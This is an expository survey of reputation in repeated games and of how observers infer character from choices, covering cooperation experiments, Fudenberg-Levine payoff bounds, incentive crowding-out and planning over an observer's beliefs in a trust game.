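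Early studies disagreed about whether people learn to reason backwards with experience. Selten and Stoecker had people play 25 matches of ten rounds, and the round in which players first intended to defect fell on average from 9.2 in the 13th match to 7.4 in the last. In Andreoni and Miller's ordinary ten-round matches, the first defection came later as players gained experience, moving from round 1.5 to round 5.5.

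*Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017), the main study by Embrey and colleagues, largely resolves the conflict. They re-analysed five earlier experiments with 340 participants and ran a new one with up to 30 matches per person. People at first switch back and forth between cooperation and defection, then gradually settle on threshold strategies, in which they cooperate until a chosen round as long as their partner does, and defect from then on. In the earlier experiments, the share of play that fitted such a strategy rose from 52% in the first match to 79% in the last. As stray defections become rarer, the first defection comes later. But people who expect their partner to defect in round 7 learn to defect in round 6, which makes it come earlier. The average round of first defection can move either way, depending on which change is faster.

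The new experiment also tested why people cooperate more in longer games. One popular explanation is that they find it hard to reason backwards through many rounds. Another is that a longer game makes a cooperative partner more valuable, while trusting the wrong person still leads to only one bad round. Embrey and colleagues considered a player whose partner will either cooperate until someone defects or always defect. In a game of H rounds, trying cooperation is worthwhile if the probability of the first kind of partner is at least ℓ / (H − 1 + ℓ − g). They used payoffs that made cooperation easier (g = 1, ℓ = 1.42) and payoffs that made it harder (g = 3, ℓ = 2.83).

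| Game | Chance of a cooperative partner needed | First-round cooperation, matches 1–15 | First-round cooperation, matches 16–30 | Last-round cooperation, matches 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult, 4 rounds | 100% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 41% | 49% | 45% | 4% |
| Difficult, 8 rounds | 41% | 49% | 57% | 4% |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 19% | 80% | 88% | 3% |

Cooperation in the two middle games requires the same chance of a cooperative partner, although one game is twice as long as the other. First-round cooperation rates in the two games did not differ significantly, which counts against the idea that people cooperate because the backward induction is too long for them. The result fits the trade-off that B faces in Kreps and colleagues' argument, but in games this short, a very small chance of a cooperative partner would not have been enough to sustain cooperation.

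### Do people need a reputation motive?

Slow learning may explain much of the cooperation that remains. Embrey and colleagues estimated how each participant learned and then simulated many more matches. In the easy eight-round game, first-round cooperation could stay above 80% even after long experience, though it was still falling slowly after 1,000 matches. In the other three games it soon fell below 10%. Removing the most cooperative people from the simulation sped up the decline only a little, which suggests that others were not cooperating mainly because of them. Nachbar (1989), in *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, also found that cooperation in evolutionary simulations could flourish for long periods before eventually dying out.

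People may also follow rules of thumb without working out what their partner would infer. Kagel and McGee let teams of two discuss their moves. The teams tried to defect one round before their opponents, but did not consider that their opponents might be planning the same thing. Cox and colleagues tested the role of doubt directly, in a version of the game where one player moves first, by showing first movers how their partners had played in an earlier experiment. If cooperation depended on uncertainty about the partner's type, this should have reduced it, but people cooperated more. Cox and colleagues explain this by proposing that players follow tit-for-tat until a round they choose in advance, using naive guesses about their partner's strategy.

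Altruism is harder to rule out, because Kreps and colleagues' theory depends on people believing that cooperative types exist, and they may really exist. In the group that changed partners every round, Andreoni and Miller found that cooperation stayed steady over 200 rounds, and they concluded that the reputations in the other groups were "well-deserved". Cooper and colleagues, who also compared single rounds with ten-round matches, thought that reputation building and altruism both played a part and that neither could explain all of their results. In the new experiment by Embrey and colleagues, nobody cooperated unconditionally, and even the most cooperative participant defected at least 34 times.

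In the longest test of this kind, Mao and colleagues had 94 people play up to 400 ten-round matches over twenty weekdays. At first, players defected in earlier and earlier rounds, but cooperation had mostly stabilised by the end of the first week. About 40% of the players never defected first, even when this cost them a significant amount. With that many conditional cooperators, a selfish player has good reason to think that a partner may be one, and can profit by acting like one until the last few rounds.

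## How much can a patient player gain from a reputation?

The equilibria described so far depend on a particular commitment type, and Fudenberg and Maskin showed how much they can change when a theorist chooses a different one. Fudenberg and Levine (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, avoid this problem by asking what a patient player can be sure of earning in every equilibrium, rather than solving for one. They assume some chance, however small, that the player is committed to its Stackelberg action, which is the action it would choose if it could bind itself publicly and let the others respond.

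Their model has one long-lived player and an endless series of opponents. Each opponent knows all the earlier actions, plays one round, and cares only about that round. In *Reputations in Repeated Games*, Mailath and Samuelson (2013) use the example of a firm that chooses high or low effort while a customer simultaneously chooses a customised or standard product. The firm's payoff is listed first.

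| | Customised product | Standard product |
|---|---|---|
| High effort | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Low effort | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Low effort saves the firm 1 whatever the customer buys. The customer prefers the customised product only if she thinks high effort is more likely than not. If the firm could bind itself to high effort, customers would buy the customised product and the firm would earn 2, its Stackelberg payoff. In a single round without commitment, it chooses low effort and earns 1. If the game is repeated, customers are sure that the firm is strategic, and the firm is patient enough, every average payoff from 1 to 2 is possible in some equilibrium.

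### Counting the doubts

Now suppose customers think there is a 1% chance that the firm is committed to high effort. Take any equilibrium, and imagine a strategic firm chooses high effort every time, whatever its equilibrium strategy is. Let p be the firm's current reputation, and let h be the current customer's estimate of the chance of high effort, taking both types into account. By Bayes' rule, high effort changes the reputation from p to p/h. Since h is at most 1, the reputation never falls.

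A customer who buys the standard product must think h is at most one half, so high effort in that round at least doubles the firm's reputation. After six such rounds, the reputation has risen from 0.01 to at least 0.64. A seventh would take it above 1, which is impossible for a probability. Customers can therefore buy the standard product in at most six rounds, which can come at any time.

The same argument works for other games. Suppose observers respond well whenever they think the chance of the Stackelberg action is above q. Each round of doubt then multiplies the reputation by at least 1/q, so the number of such rounds is at most

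log(prior) / log(q).

With a prior of 0.01 and q = 0.5, this comes to 6.6, which means six whole rounds.

For the firm, the worst case is that all six come at the start. It then earns 0 in each of them and 2 in every later round, for a discounted average of 2δ⁶. If an equilibrium gave it less than this, it would do better to switch to high effort in every round, so no equilibrium can. Manea (2016), in *Reputation*, gives the general form of the bound. If K is the largest possible number of doubts, u* the Stackelberg payoff and m the least that the Stackelberg action can earn in a round, the player's average payoff is at least

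δᴷu* + (1 − δᴷ)m.

The table shows the resulting guarantee for the firm.

| Prior | Most rounds of doubt | Guarantee if δ = 0.9 | Guarantee if δ = 0.99 | Guarantee if δ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in a hundred | 6 | 1.06 | 1.88 | 1.99 |
| One in a million | 19 | 0.27 | 1.65 | 1.96 |

An impatient firm gains little or nothing from the guarantee, since it can always earn at least 1 from low effort. For a very patient firm, even a prior of one in a million is almost as good as a binding commitment. How patient the firm must be depends on the prior, however, because for any fixed discount factor the guarantee disappears if the prior is small enough.

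### What the guarantee covers

The proof works for any equilibrium, and Wolitzky points out that the players need not be in equilibrium at all. The proof requires only that customers respond optimally to some strategy that a strategic firm might follow, and that the firm responds optimally to the customers.

It also doesn't matter what other types the customers have in mind. They may think the firm is much more likely to always choose low effort, or to follow some odd pattern, than to be committed to high effort. Such suspicions affect h, but the maximum number of doubts depends only on the prior for the Stackelberg type. This answers much of the objection that the theorist can get any result by choosing the type, because observers only have to give some weight to one fairly natural type.

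The guarantee applies to the firm's payoff and only loosely constrains its conduct. A strategic firm could secure almost 2 by always working hard, but it may be able to earn as much with less work. In *Equilibrium Behaviors in Repeated Games*, Li and Pei (2020) calculate the smallest share of the time that a patient player can choose its Stackelberg action in any equilibrium. For this firm, the share is one third, with earlier rounds given more weight according to the discount factor. For two thirds of the time, the firm works hard in half the rounds on average, which is just enough for customers to buy the customised product, and earns 2.5. For the remaining third, it makes no effort, customers buy the standard product, and it earns 1, which brings its overall average to 2.

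Customers do much worse, averaging about 1.33, compared with 3 if the firm always worked hard and 1 if it never did. The firm works hard more often in other equilibria, up to all of the time, and we cannot tell from the theory which equilibrium to expect. Li and Pei therefore look for policies that would improve the worst case. A tax on the customised product would help, because customers would then demand a higher chance of effort before buying it. In their version of the entry game, a small subsidy for entrants makes the incumbent fight more often in the worst case, but the incumbent stops fighting if the subsidy is large enough to make entry worthwhile despite a fight.

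### Noisy evidence

Customers often see how a product turned out but not how hard the firm worked. Suppose the result is good two times in three after high effort and one time in three after low effort. Even a committed firm will then get some bad results, so its reputation can fall as well as rise, and the simple doubling argument fails. Fudenberg and Levine (1992), in *Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed*, proved bounds for this case. Gossner (2011), in *Simple bounds on the value of a reputation*, derived explicit bounds by measuring how wrong the observers' predictions can be.

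If a result x has true probability P(x) and the customer expects it with probability Q(x), the error in her prediction is the relative entropy, the sum over all results of

P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)).

A customer's error in one round, measured by relative entropy, is zero if her prediction is right, and otherwise measures how strongly one result counts against it on average. Customers who start with a 1% belief that the firm is committed must assign every possible record at least 1% of the probability it would have if the firm were committed. Any record is therefore at most 100 times as likely under commitment as customers predict, and the natural logarithm of that ratio is at most log 100, or about 4.6. The relative entropy of a whole record is the sum of the expected errors in each round. So if the firm always works hard, its customers' expected errors add up to at most about 4.6, however long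 the game lasts.

When customers can see effort directly, each doubt involves an error of at least log 2, or 0.69, and dividing 4.6 by 0.69 gives 6.6 again. With the noisy results, a customer who thinks high effort has an even chance expects a good result half the time instead of two thirds. Her error is only 0.057, so the expected number of doubts can be as high as 81. By the formula in Mailath and Samuelson, a firm with δ = 0.999 is then guaranteed 1.84 instead of 1.99. With δ = 0.99, the guarantee is 0.37, which is too low to be useful.

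Noise therefore weakens the guarantee, but it can also make a reputation more valuable. Mailath and Samuelson note that with this much noise, a firm that customers know to be strategic will choose low effort in every round and earn 1, however patient it is. But if customers are slightly unsure of its type, a very patient firm can earn almost 2.

The same methods cover commitment types that randomise, because a single action is only noisy evidence of how often a firm works hard. A firm that could bind itself to high effort just over half the time would earn nearly 2.5, since customers would still buy the customised product. If customers believe that such types may exist, a patient strategic firm can earn nearly as much by imitating one. The most profitable reputation may therefore be for working hard just often enough to keep customers buying that product. All these guarantees apply to payoffs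 counted from the first round, and a strategic player's reputation may still wear away in the long run when actions are observed with noise.

### When confidence does not bring the right response

A customer who plays once and expects high effort buys the customised product, because nothing that happens later affects her. An opponent who stays for the whole game also has to consider how the other player will react to her choice, which she cannot learn by watching that player repeat the same action.

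Mailath and Samuelson adapt an example from the economist Klaus Schmidt. In one version, the payoffs are as follows.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 10, 10 | 0, 0 | −7, 9 |
| Bottom | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

The row player would like a reputation for choosing Top, because the column player's best response to Top is Left, which gives each of them 10. The column player thinks there is an 80% chance that the row player is strategic, a 10% chance that it is committed to Top, and a 10% chance that it is an enforcer. An enforcer chooses Top as long as she alternates between Left and Right, and switches permanently to Bottom if she stops.

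In one equilibrium, the row player always chooses Top and the column player alternates. She is sure the row player will choose Top in the next round, and choosing Left instead of Right would gain her 1 in that round. But alternating earns her 9.5 on average, and if she departed from the pattern, she would have a 90% chance of getting 10 from then on and a 10% chance of getting at most 1, an average of at most 9.1. She therefore keeps alternating and never finds out whether the enforcer exists. The row player averages 1.5 instead of 10, even if it is far more patient than she is.

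The guarantee still holds if the Stackelberg action limits the opponent to the lowest payoff the other player can impose on her. She then has no worse punishment to fear, so she may as well respond optimally. Threats are more likely than promises to meet this condition. In the product game, high effort gives the customer 3 when the firm could hold her to 1, so a long-lived customer would still have something to lose. Cripps, Schmidt and Thomas (1996), in *Reputation in perturbed repeated games*, found a guarantee that applies even when the opponent is long-lived, though it is generally lower than Fudenberg and Levine's. Wolitzky adds that noise can help because it occasionally triggers the other player's punishments and rewards by accident, letting the opponent see them.

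When both players are equally patient, reputation may not secure high payoffs even if their interests coincide. Suppose each gets 1 if both choose B and 0 otherwise, and each may be committed to B. Wolitzky describes a result by Cripps and Thomas that this game has equilibria in which both earn almost nothing, provided that commitment is unlikely enough and the players are patient enough. A more patient player is willing to repeat B for longer to convince its opponent, but the equally patient opponent also waits for stronger evidence before responding. Cripps and Thomas (1997), in *Reputation and Perfection in Repeated Common Interest Games*, show that similar failures occur in a wide class of games when only one player's type is in doubt. If the players want to commit to incompatible actions, they can't both get their Stackelberg payoffs.

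Observers who play only once may also respond in ways that hurt the patient player if they care about more than its conduct. In Pei (2018), *Reputation Effects under Interdependent Values*, an incumbent knows more than its rivals about demand in its market. A rival that enters and faces a fight loses 1 if customers are very sensitive to price, but gains 1 if they are less sensitive. An incumbent that always fights will convince its rivals that it will fight again, but they will enter anyway if they also take the fighting as a sign that customers are less sensitive to price.

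The original guarantee then holds only if the incumbent is sufficiently likely to be committed, compared with the chance that it is strategic and in the market where rivals should enter. Pei finds that a patient incumbent in the market where rivals would lose by entering can still secure its full commitment payoff if fighting costs less there than in the other market and rivals initially think this market is the more likely one. Fighting then also suggests that demand makes entry unprofitable. Wolitzky gives the example of a restaurant whose customers want a talented and hard-working cook. If hard work comes more easily to talented cooks, it is evidence of both qualities.

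### When doubt cuts off the evidence

A firm can tolerate six doubtful customers only if more customers will follow. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (Luo, 2025) studies games that the players' actions can end permanently, for instance when a successful entrant drives out the incumbent. If each round with a doubtful customer had an even chance of ending the game, a player would have less than a 2% chance of surviving six such rounds.

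Luo shows that in some of these games a player can end up with almost nothing, even if everyone sees its actions perfectly and its Stackelberg payoff is very high. In the equilibria that produce this result, the player reveals early on that it is strategic, in return for a reward it will probably not survive to collect. These equilibria require observers to sometimes behave differently despite holding the same beliefs about the player's type. If observers' behavior depends only on those beliefs, and survival is valuable enough to make up for the payoff lost by taking the Stackelberg action, the player takes that action in every round and gets its full Stackelberg payoff.

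Doubt can also prevent players from learning about a player's type while the game continues. In the product game, the firm chooses its effort regardless of what the customer buys, so later customers learn from every round. In a trust game, an investor who keeps her money learns nothing about the trustee, and neither does anyone watching. Mailath and Samuelson describe a purchase game with this structure, which has an equilibrium where the firm earns nothing even if customers think it may be committed to high effort. Fudenberg and Levine warned in their original paper that the result needs modifying when players do not move simultaneously.

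The chain-store game avoids the problem, although its players also move in turn, because a rival that doubts the incumbent's threat enters the market, and everyone sees how the incumbent responds. Someone who doubts a promise stays away and so doesn't learn whether it would have been kept. The guarantee is therefore more secure for a player that wants to deter others than for one that wants their trust.

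### When observers misread the record

Even a complete record of actions may leave out the reasons for them. The strategist Thomas Schelling observed that a threat to shoot anyone who takes another step works only with an implied promise not to shoot those who stop. A defender with this policy needs a reputation for fighting when attacked and not otherwise. *Marginal Reputation* (Luo and Wolitzky, 2024) studies a defender that receives a private and slightly unreliable signal of whether the current opponent has attacked. Later opponents see how often it has fought but not what signals it received. If it has fought half the time, they can't tell whether it was responding to attacks or fighting at random.

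Whether opponents give the defender the benefit of the doubt depends on when fighting lowers the defender's payoff less. In the model, not fighting earns the defender 1 after a quiet signal and y after a signal of attack. Fighting earns it x after a quiet signal and 0 after a signal of attack. Fighting therefore lowers its payoff by 1 − x after a quiet signal and by y after a signal of attack. If y is smaller than 1 − x, a defender that has to fight a certain share of the time prefers to do so after a signal of attack. Opponents can work this out, so the defender's record deters them. If y is larger, a strategic defender would rather fight after a quiet signal, and its record deters nobody.

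For example, if signals are right 90% of the time and y = 0.6, a patient defender can secure 0.9 when x = 0.2. When x = 0.6, its worst equilibrium payoff falls to about 0.64 if commitment is very unlikely. Reducing the defender's loss from unprovoked fights thus hurts it, because opponents no longer believe that its fights were provoked.

Observers may also be wrong about what a committed player's record should look like. In *The fragility of reputation effects*, Vong (2026) studies this mistake using the firm whose effort customers cannot see. In the earlier example, high effort brings good results two thirds of the time. Suppose customers are right about what a strategic firm can achieve, but think a committed firm is exceptionally careful and would have good results 70% of the time. According to Vong, any such overestimate, however slight, destroys the whole benefit of reputation for a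 very patient firm, which can then earn no more than 1.

No firm can reach 70%, so in the long run a strategic firm's results always fit its own type better than they fit the customers' idea of a committed one. The difference is slight, but with these numbers it is typically enough to halve the firm's odds of being committed within about every 270 rounds. A very patient firm cares about thousands of rounds, and for most of them its reputation is close to zero.

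A mistake of this kind can be harmless if the firm can meet the mistaken standard. Suppose the commitment type works hard only 60% of the time and so gets good results about 53% of the time, but customers expect good results 55% of the time. A strategic firm can meet that expectation by working hard 65% of the time. If it is patient, it can then secure at least what it would earn by committing to that level of effort.

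## How do observers infer character from choices?

In most of the models so far, observers already know how often each type would take each action. People judging a colleague or a stranger usually have to work this out by asking what someone with particular values would do in that situation. Cognitive scientists call this inverse planning. The observer assumes that a person chooses roughly in line with her values, and infers the values that best explain her choice. In *Inferring Trustworthiness From Moral Decision Making*, a conversation published by Edge, the psychologist Molly Crockett describes trust in similar terms. She can't observe another person's thoughts directly, but she can infer from his decisions how much he values different outcomes.

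### From a gift to a motive

People don't always choose the option that is best by their own values, so the observer needs a rule that makes better options more likely without making them certain. A common choice is the softmax rule, which gives option x the probability

exp(β U(x)) / Σ exp(β U(z)).

Here U(x) is the value of option x to the person, and the sum runs over all options z. The parameter β measures how reliably she chooses options she values more. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she becomes more likely to pick the best option.

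Suppose that giving costs 1 and brings someone else 3. A selfish type puts weight 0 on the other person's gain, so a gift is worth −1 to it. A caring type puts weight 1 on that gain, so a gift is worth −1 + 3 = 2. Keeping the money is worth 0 to both. With β = 1, the selfish type gives with probability 1/(1 + e) = 0.27, and the caring type with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²) = 0.88. If the observer starts with an even chance that the person is caring, Bayes' rule raises this after a gift to

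(0.5 × 0.88) / (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.27) = 0.77.

Now suppose someone pays givers 2. Giving is then worth 1 to the selfish type and 4 to the caring type, so both usually give.

| | Selfish type gives | Caring type gives | Belief in "caring" after a gift | Belief in "caring" after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No payment | 27% | 88% | 0.77 | 0.14 |
| Givers receive 2 | 73% | 98% | 0.57 | 0.06 |

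The payment makes a gift much weaker evidence of caring, and a refusal somewhat stronger evidence of selfishness. The effect is stronger if people more reliably choose the option they prefer. With β = 3, an unpaid gift raises the observer's belief that the giver cares to 0.95, while a paid gift raises it only to 0.51.

Under this rule, a person's reputation can also recover from a lapse. Kreps and Wilson's incumbent permanently loses its reputation if it shares the market once. Here, even a caring person refuses 12% of the time, so observers who see an unpaid refusal still believe the person may be caring, and later gifts can strengthen that belief.

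### Why rewards can spoil the signal

In *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, Bénabou and Tirole (2006) use this kind of inference to explain why paying people to do good sometimes backfires. In their model, people contribute because they care about the cause, want the reward, and want others to think they are generous. Observers see only the contribution, which reflects all three motives.

In the giving example, everyone values the payment equally, so paying givers just makes giving more common. Bénabou and Tirole let people differ in how much they value money as well as in how much they care. When someone contributes more than expected, observers then attribute only part of the excess to caring. If the two traits are unrelated and normally distributed, that part is

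1 / (1 + y²s²),

where y is the reward per unit contributed and s compares how widely people vary in their desire for money with how widely they vary in caring. If s = 1, observers attribute half the excess to caring when the reward is 1, and a fifth when it is 2.

A reward therefore adds one motive for contributing and weakens another. With the numbers that Bénabou and Tirole use for one illustration, the average contribution is

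4 + 3y + 44 / (1 + 0.04y²).

The 4 comes from caring, the 3y from the reward and the rest from the wish to look generous. Without a reward, people contribute 48 on average. A very small reward raises this slightly, but a reward of 5 reduces it to 41, and any reward between about 2 and 13 leads to lower contributions than no reward. The fall depends on a strong concern for reputation, which the 44 represents. If it were 20, contributions would rise with every increase in the reward.

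Bénabou and Tirole compare their theory with an experiment by Mellström and Johannesson, who asked 238 people whether they would join a blood-donor programme.

| | Women willing | Men willing |
|---|---|---|
| No payment | 52% | 28% |
| About $7 | 30% | 37% |
| About $7, which donors could pass on to charity | 53% | 33% |

If women care more about being seen as compassionate, the theory explains why payment discouraged them and why the charity option reversed that effect. But the experiment did not establish that premise, and its six groups were small, averaging 40 people each. Bénabou and Tirole also cite an earlier finding by Upton that payment attracted new blood donors but reduced donations from people who had regularly given for free.

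Praise, like money, can make observers doubt a person's motives. Publicity makes people more eager to look good, but if some care about their image much more than others, observers begin to suspect that good deeds are done for show. Bénabou and Tirole note that anonymous gifts, which avoid this suspicion, are widely considered the most admirable, yet they typically make up less than 1% of donations.

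### Speed, and helping without looking

An observer who sees only what someone chose can't tell how close that person came to choosing otherwise. Hesitation offers a clue, since a decision should take longer when the reasons on each side are nearly balanced. In *How Quick Decisions Illuminate Moral Character* (2012), Critcher, Inbar and Pizarro tested whether people use this clue. They told 119 people about two men who had each found a wallet full of cash. One decided quickly what to do and the other only after long deliberation. Participants thought the quick man had the better character when both men handed in the wallet, and the worse character when both kept the money.

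In a second experiment, 553 students read about a struggling mother whose rich employer seemed suspiciously interested in her son. He offered to triple her salary if she let him adopt the boy, and she took either three seconds or three days to answer. Students who read that she accepted judged her more harshly if she had answered quickly, and thought she was more strongly driven by money. If she refused, a quick answer improved their opinion of her only slightly, and the difference was not statistically significant at the 5% level.

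*Cooperate without looking* (Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak, 2015) explains why people might benefit from ignoring what they would give up by helping. In each round of its game, one player receives an envelope with the size of the temptation to defect written inside. She chooses whether to look, then whether to cooperate. Her partner sees both choices and then continues or ends the relationship.

Suppose cooperating earns her 1 per round, and the relationship has an 80% chance of surviving each round if her partner wants to continue. Lasting cooperation is then worth 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 to her. Defecting usually earns her 2, but in one round out of five it earns her 10. If her partner leaves only when she defects, she will look at the payoff before choosing, and defect when it is 10. If he leaves as soon as she looks, she can no longer wait for a 10 before defecting. Defecting without looking would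 earn her 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6 on average, less than 5, so she cooperates without looking.

Her partner has good reason to care about this if her rare defections would hurt him badly. If he gains 1 when she cooperates and loses 5 when she defects, and she defects one time in five, he loses 0.2 per round on average and would do better alone. The game has other equilibria, including one in which she always defects and he always leaves. Hoffman and colleagues also simulated populations that gradually adopt more successful strategies, and cooperation without looking emerged in some of them.

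*Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) reports two experiments testing whether people cooperate without weighing the cost in order to appear trustworthy. In one, participants could choose whether to find out the exact cost of cooperating, and in the other the experimenters measured how long participants took to decide. People were more likely to cooperate without calculating when others could observe how they decided. Observers trusted uncalculating cooperators more than calculating ones, and the uncalculating cooperators were in fact more trustworthy.

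In *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*, Engeler and Raihani (2024) repeated the test on a larger scale, planning for 13,060 participants across five experiments. A potential helper with 10 pence could give 15 pence to someone whom another player had apparently cheated. Helping would cost her between nothing and 10 pence, and she could check the exact cost before deciding. Another participant then decided how much money to entrust to her. Helpers who did not check were again more trustworthy, but the evidence that observers trusted them more was mixed.

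The pattern did not hold for people who could pay to punish the cheat. Among them, deciding without checking the cost was a good sign only in those who chose not to punish. Engeler and Raihani had expected it to be a good sign in non-punishers, because someone who declines without checking would presumably not punish even if it were free, which suggests that they dislike harming others. Observers can thus infer different motives from the same cue, depending on the choice that was made.

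### Refusing to sacrifice one person for several

A person's moral judgments also affect how much others trust her. In *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016) studied dilemmas in which killing one person would save several others, and found that people place more trust in someone who rejects the sacrifice than in someone who accepts it. FORRT, which keeps an atlas of replications, lists one replication attempt, by Bostyn and Roets (2017), who confirmed the main finding in social dilemma games.

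This is puzzling if trust depends only on how much someone cares about others, since the person who accepts the sacrifice wants to save more lives. In the conversation with Crockett, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman pointed out that someone who judges actions by their consequences might sometimes break a rule when dealing with you. Pizarro gave a different reason in a press release on Newswise, saying that the rules people admire tend to stress respect for what others want. Either way, a potential partner wants to know how this person will treat him, and he can't be sure of that from the person's concern for the general good.

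Everett and colleagues suggest that people may have evolved certain moral intuitions because having them makes a person more likely to be chosen as a partner. If so, someone's moral judgment may improve her reputation without her intending it to.

### Changing one's mind about someone

*Beliefs about bad people are volatile* (Siegel, Mathys and colleagues, 2018) measured how people's impressions of others develop over many choices. Participants watched two "deciders" choose how many painful electric shocks to give someone else in exchange for money. A computer model generated the deciders' choices. The "good" decider required about £2.40 per shock, compared with about £0.43 for the "bad" one. Participants predicted each choice, saw whether they were right, and regularly rated the decider from "nasty" to "nice".

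In a study by Siegel and colleagues, 163 participants learned to distinguish well between a good decider and a bad one. They entrusted the good decider with 7.15 on average and the bad one with 3.36. But they were less certain about the bad decider, and their beliefs about him shifted more readily. The choices can't explain this, because Siegel and colleagues designed them so that an ideal Bayesian observer would learn equally fast about both deciders. When participants watched basketball players of high and low skill, their certainty and readiness to change their beliefs did not differ in this way.

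In a further study with 364 participants, the decider's behaviour changed partway through. Ratings moved by an average of 19 points for deciders who started out bad and 15 for those who started out good. The direction of the change mattered more, with ratings moving 22 points when behaviour got worse and 11 when it improved. A bad reputation is therefore easier to revise than a good one, especially when conduct improves, but worse behaviour still lowers ratings more than better behaviour raises them. Siegel and colleagues caution that taking money for painful but harmless shocks is a mild offence, and people may be less ready to revise their opinion of someone who has committed assault or murder.

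Crockett, Everett and colleagues (2021) reviewed this work and concluded that people broadly follow Bayesian principles when they judge character, but depart from them in ways that may help maintain relationships.

### Cooperating with those who seem to care

An agent can use the same inference to decide whom to help. In *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025) study agents that reason about others this way. "Theory of mind" is the ability to attribute beliefs and motives to others.

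We can use the giving example to build a simple cooperator of this kind, which weights its partner's gain by its belief that the partner is caring. Helping lowers its own payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 3, so it helps whenever that belief is above one third. The belief starts at 0.5, so the cooperator helps. If the partner doesn't help in return, the belief falls to 0.14 and the cooperator stops. If the partner then helps once without getting help in return, the belief rises to 0.35 and the cooperator starts helping again.

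Tit-for-tat would also return to cooperation after one gift, even if someone had paid the partner to give it. The Bayesian cooperator would help again only after seeing four paid gifts. It can also learn from how people treat others, so it can judge someone it has never met.

### When the agent expects to be watched

This cooperator's serious weakness is that it treats every choice as a sincere expression of the partner's values. If a selfish partner understands this and refuses only every third time, the two gifts raise the odds that the partner is caring more than the one refusal lowers them. Over 30 rounds, the cooperator's belief that the partner is caring climbs from 0.5 to above 0.99. It keeps helping throughout and treats the refusals as occasional slips. A planner that can predict an observer's inferences can exploit any observer who doesn't expect such planning.

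An observer can avoid overestimating how caring an agent is by including reputation among the agent's possible motives, as Bénabou and Tirole do. Suppose each gift earns the giver goodwill worth 3, whatever the giver's type. The selfish type now gives 88% of the time and the caring type 99%. An observer who accounts for the goodwill raises its belief that the giver is caring to only 0.53 after one gift and 0.59 after three, while an observer who overlooks it reaches 0.97 after three. But the value of the goodwill depends on what observers conclude from a gift, so a fully consistent observer has to solve for both together, as in the equilibrium models.

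Observers who consider how someone decided, as well as what they chose, can still be misled, because people also manage how their decision-making looks. Jordan and colleagues' participants calculated less when others could see them deciding. But those who cooperated without calculating were more trustworthy on average, so the cue was still somewhat informative.

A signal can stay informative even when dishonest senders could imitate it, if honest senders lose less by sending it or gain more from it. *Cooperating to show that you care* gives the example of a good fighter, who risks less by picking fights because he is less likely to be hurt. Not looking in the envelope to see how large the temptation is works similarly. Someone who would cooperate anyway loses little by not looking, but someone waiting for a large temptation gives up the chance to take it.

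Such a signal is informative because sending it is a greater burden for some types than for others, and this difference need not depend on how much good the signal does. In the model in *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules*, patient people are more willing to contribute to a joint project and more likely to repay trust later, so observers trust those who contribute. The conditions for this trust don't depend on how much the project benefits anyone. Observers may demand a burdensome show of loyalty that helps nobody, even from people who claim a legitimate excuse.

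## How does an agent plan over what others believe about it?

An agent that understands how an observer learns from its choices can predict what the observer will believe after each choice and how the observer will then treat it. The agent can then treat building a reputation as an ordinary planning problem, with the observer's belief as part of the state of the game, like the position of the pieces in chess. Each action brings an immediate reward and also changes the observer's belief, and the agent looks for the sequence of actions with the highest total reward.

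### Three rounds of trust

Suppose an observer decides in each of three rounds whether to trust a planner with some money. When trusted, the planner earns 1 by returning a share and 3 by keeping everything. The observer thinks the planner is either reliable and always returns a share, or selfish and does so only 20% of the time. The observer initially considers the two types equally likely, and trusts the planner as long as it assigns a probability of at least 0.5 to the planner being reliable. The planner is in fact selfish, and it knows how the observer thinks.

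By Bayes' rule, giving back once raises the belief from 0.50 to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.83, and doing so again raises it to 0.96. Keeping the money reduces the belief to zero, after which the planner earns nothing more. The planner finds its best plan by backward induction, starting with the last round.

| Round | Observer's belief | Total from here if the planner gives back | Total from here if it keeps |
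|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.96 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 1 + 3 = 4 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 + 4 = 5 | 3 |

The planner therefore gives the money back in rounds 1 and 2 and keeps it in round 3, for a total of 5. Keeping it in round 1 would have earned 3.

In round 1, giving money back costs the planner 2 immediately and gains it 4 later. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) likewise divides an action's value into an immediate effect and a later one. The later effect depends on how much the action changes the observer's belief, how much that belief changes what the observer does, and how much the planner cares about the difference. In round 3, the planner keeps the money because there is no later decision for the belief to affect.

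Because this observer never forgives, the planner only needs to know whether it still has the observer's trust. The exact belief matters more if the observer thinks even reliable types keep the money 10% of the time. Giving back then multiplies the odds of "reliable" by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, and keeping divides them by 0.8/0.1 = 8. In a five-round game, the planner can give back twice, keep the money in round 3, give back in round 4 and keep it again in round 5. The observer's belief that the planner is reliable starts at 0.50 and moves to 0.82, 0.95, 0.72 and 0.92 over the first four rounds, so the observer trusts the planner in all five. The planner earns 9, compared with 7 from the unforgiving observer.

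### An observer who expects imitation

Both of these observers assume that a selfish planner gives money back at random, with the same probability in the first round as in the last. An equilibrium observer knows that selfish planners imitate reliable ones and knows when they will stop. To compare the two kinds of observer, suppose that reliable planners always give money back, that each observer starts with a 0.40 belief that the planner is reliable, and that each trusts the planner whenever it thinks the chance of getting money back is at least 0.50.

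| | Naive observer | Equilibrium observer |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in round 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Belief in round 2, after one return | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Belief in round 3, after two returns | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| Chance that a selfish planner gives back in round 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Chance that the observer trusts in round 3 | 1 | 2/3 |
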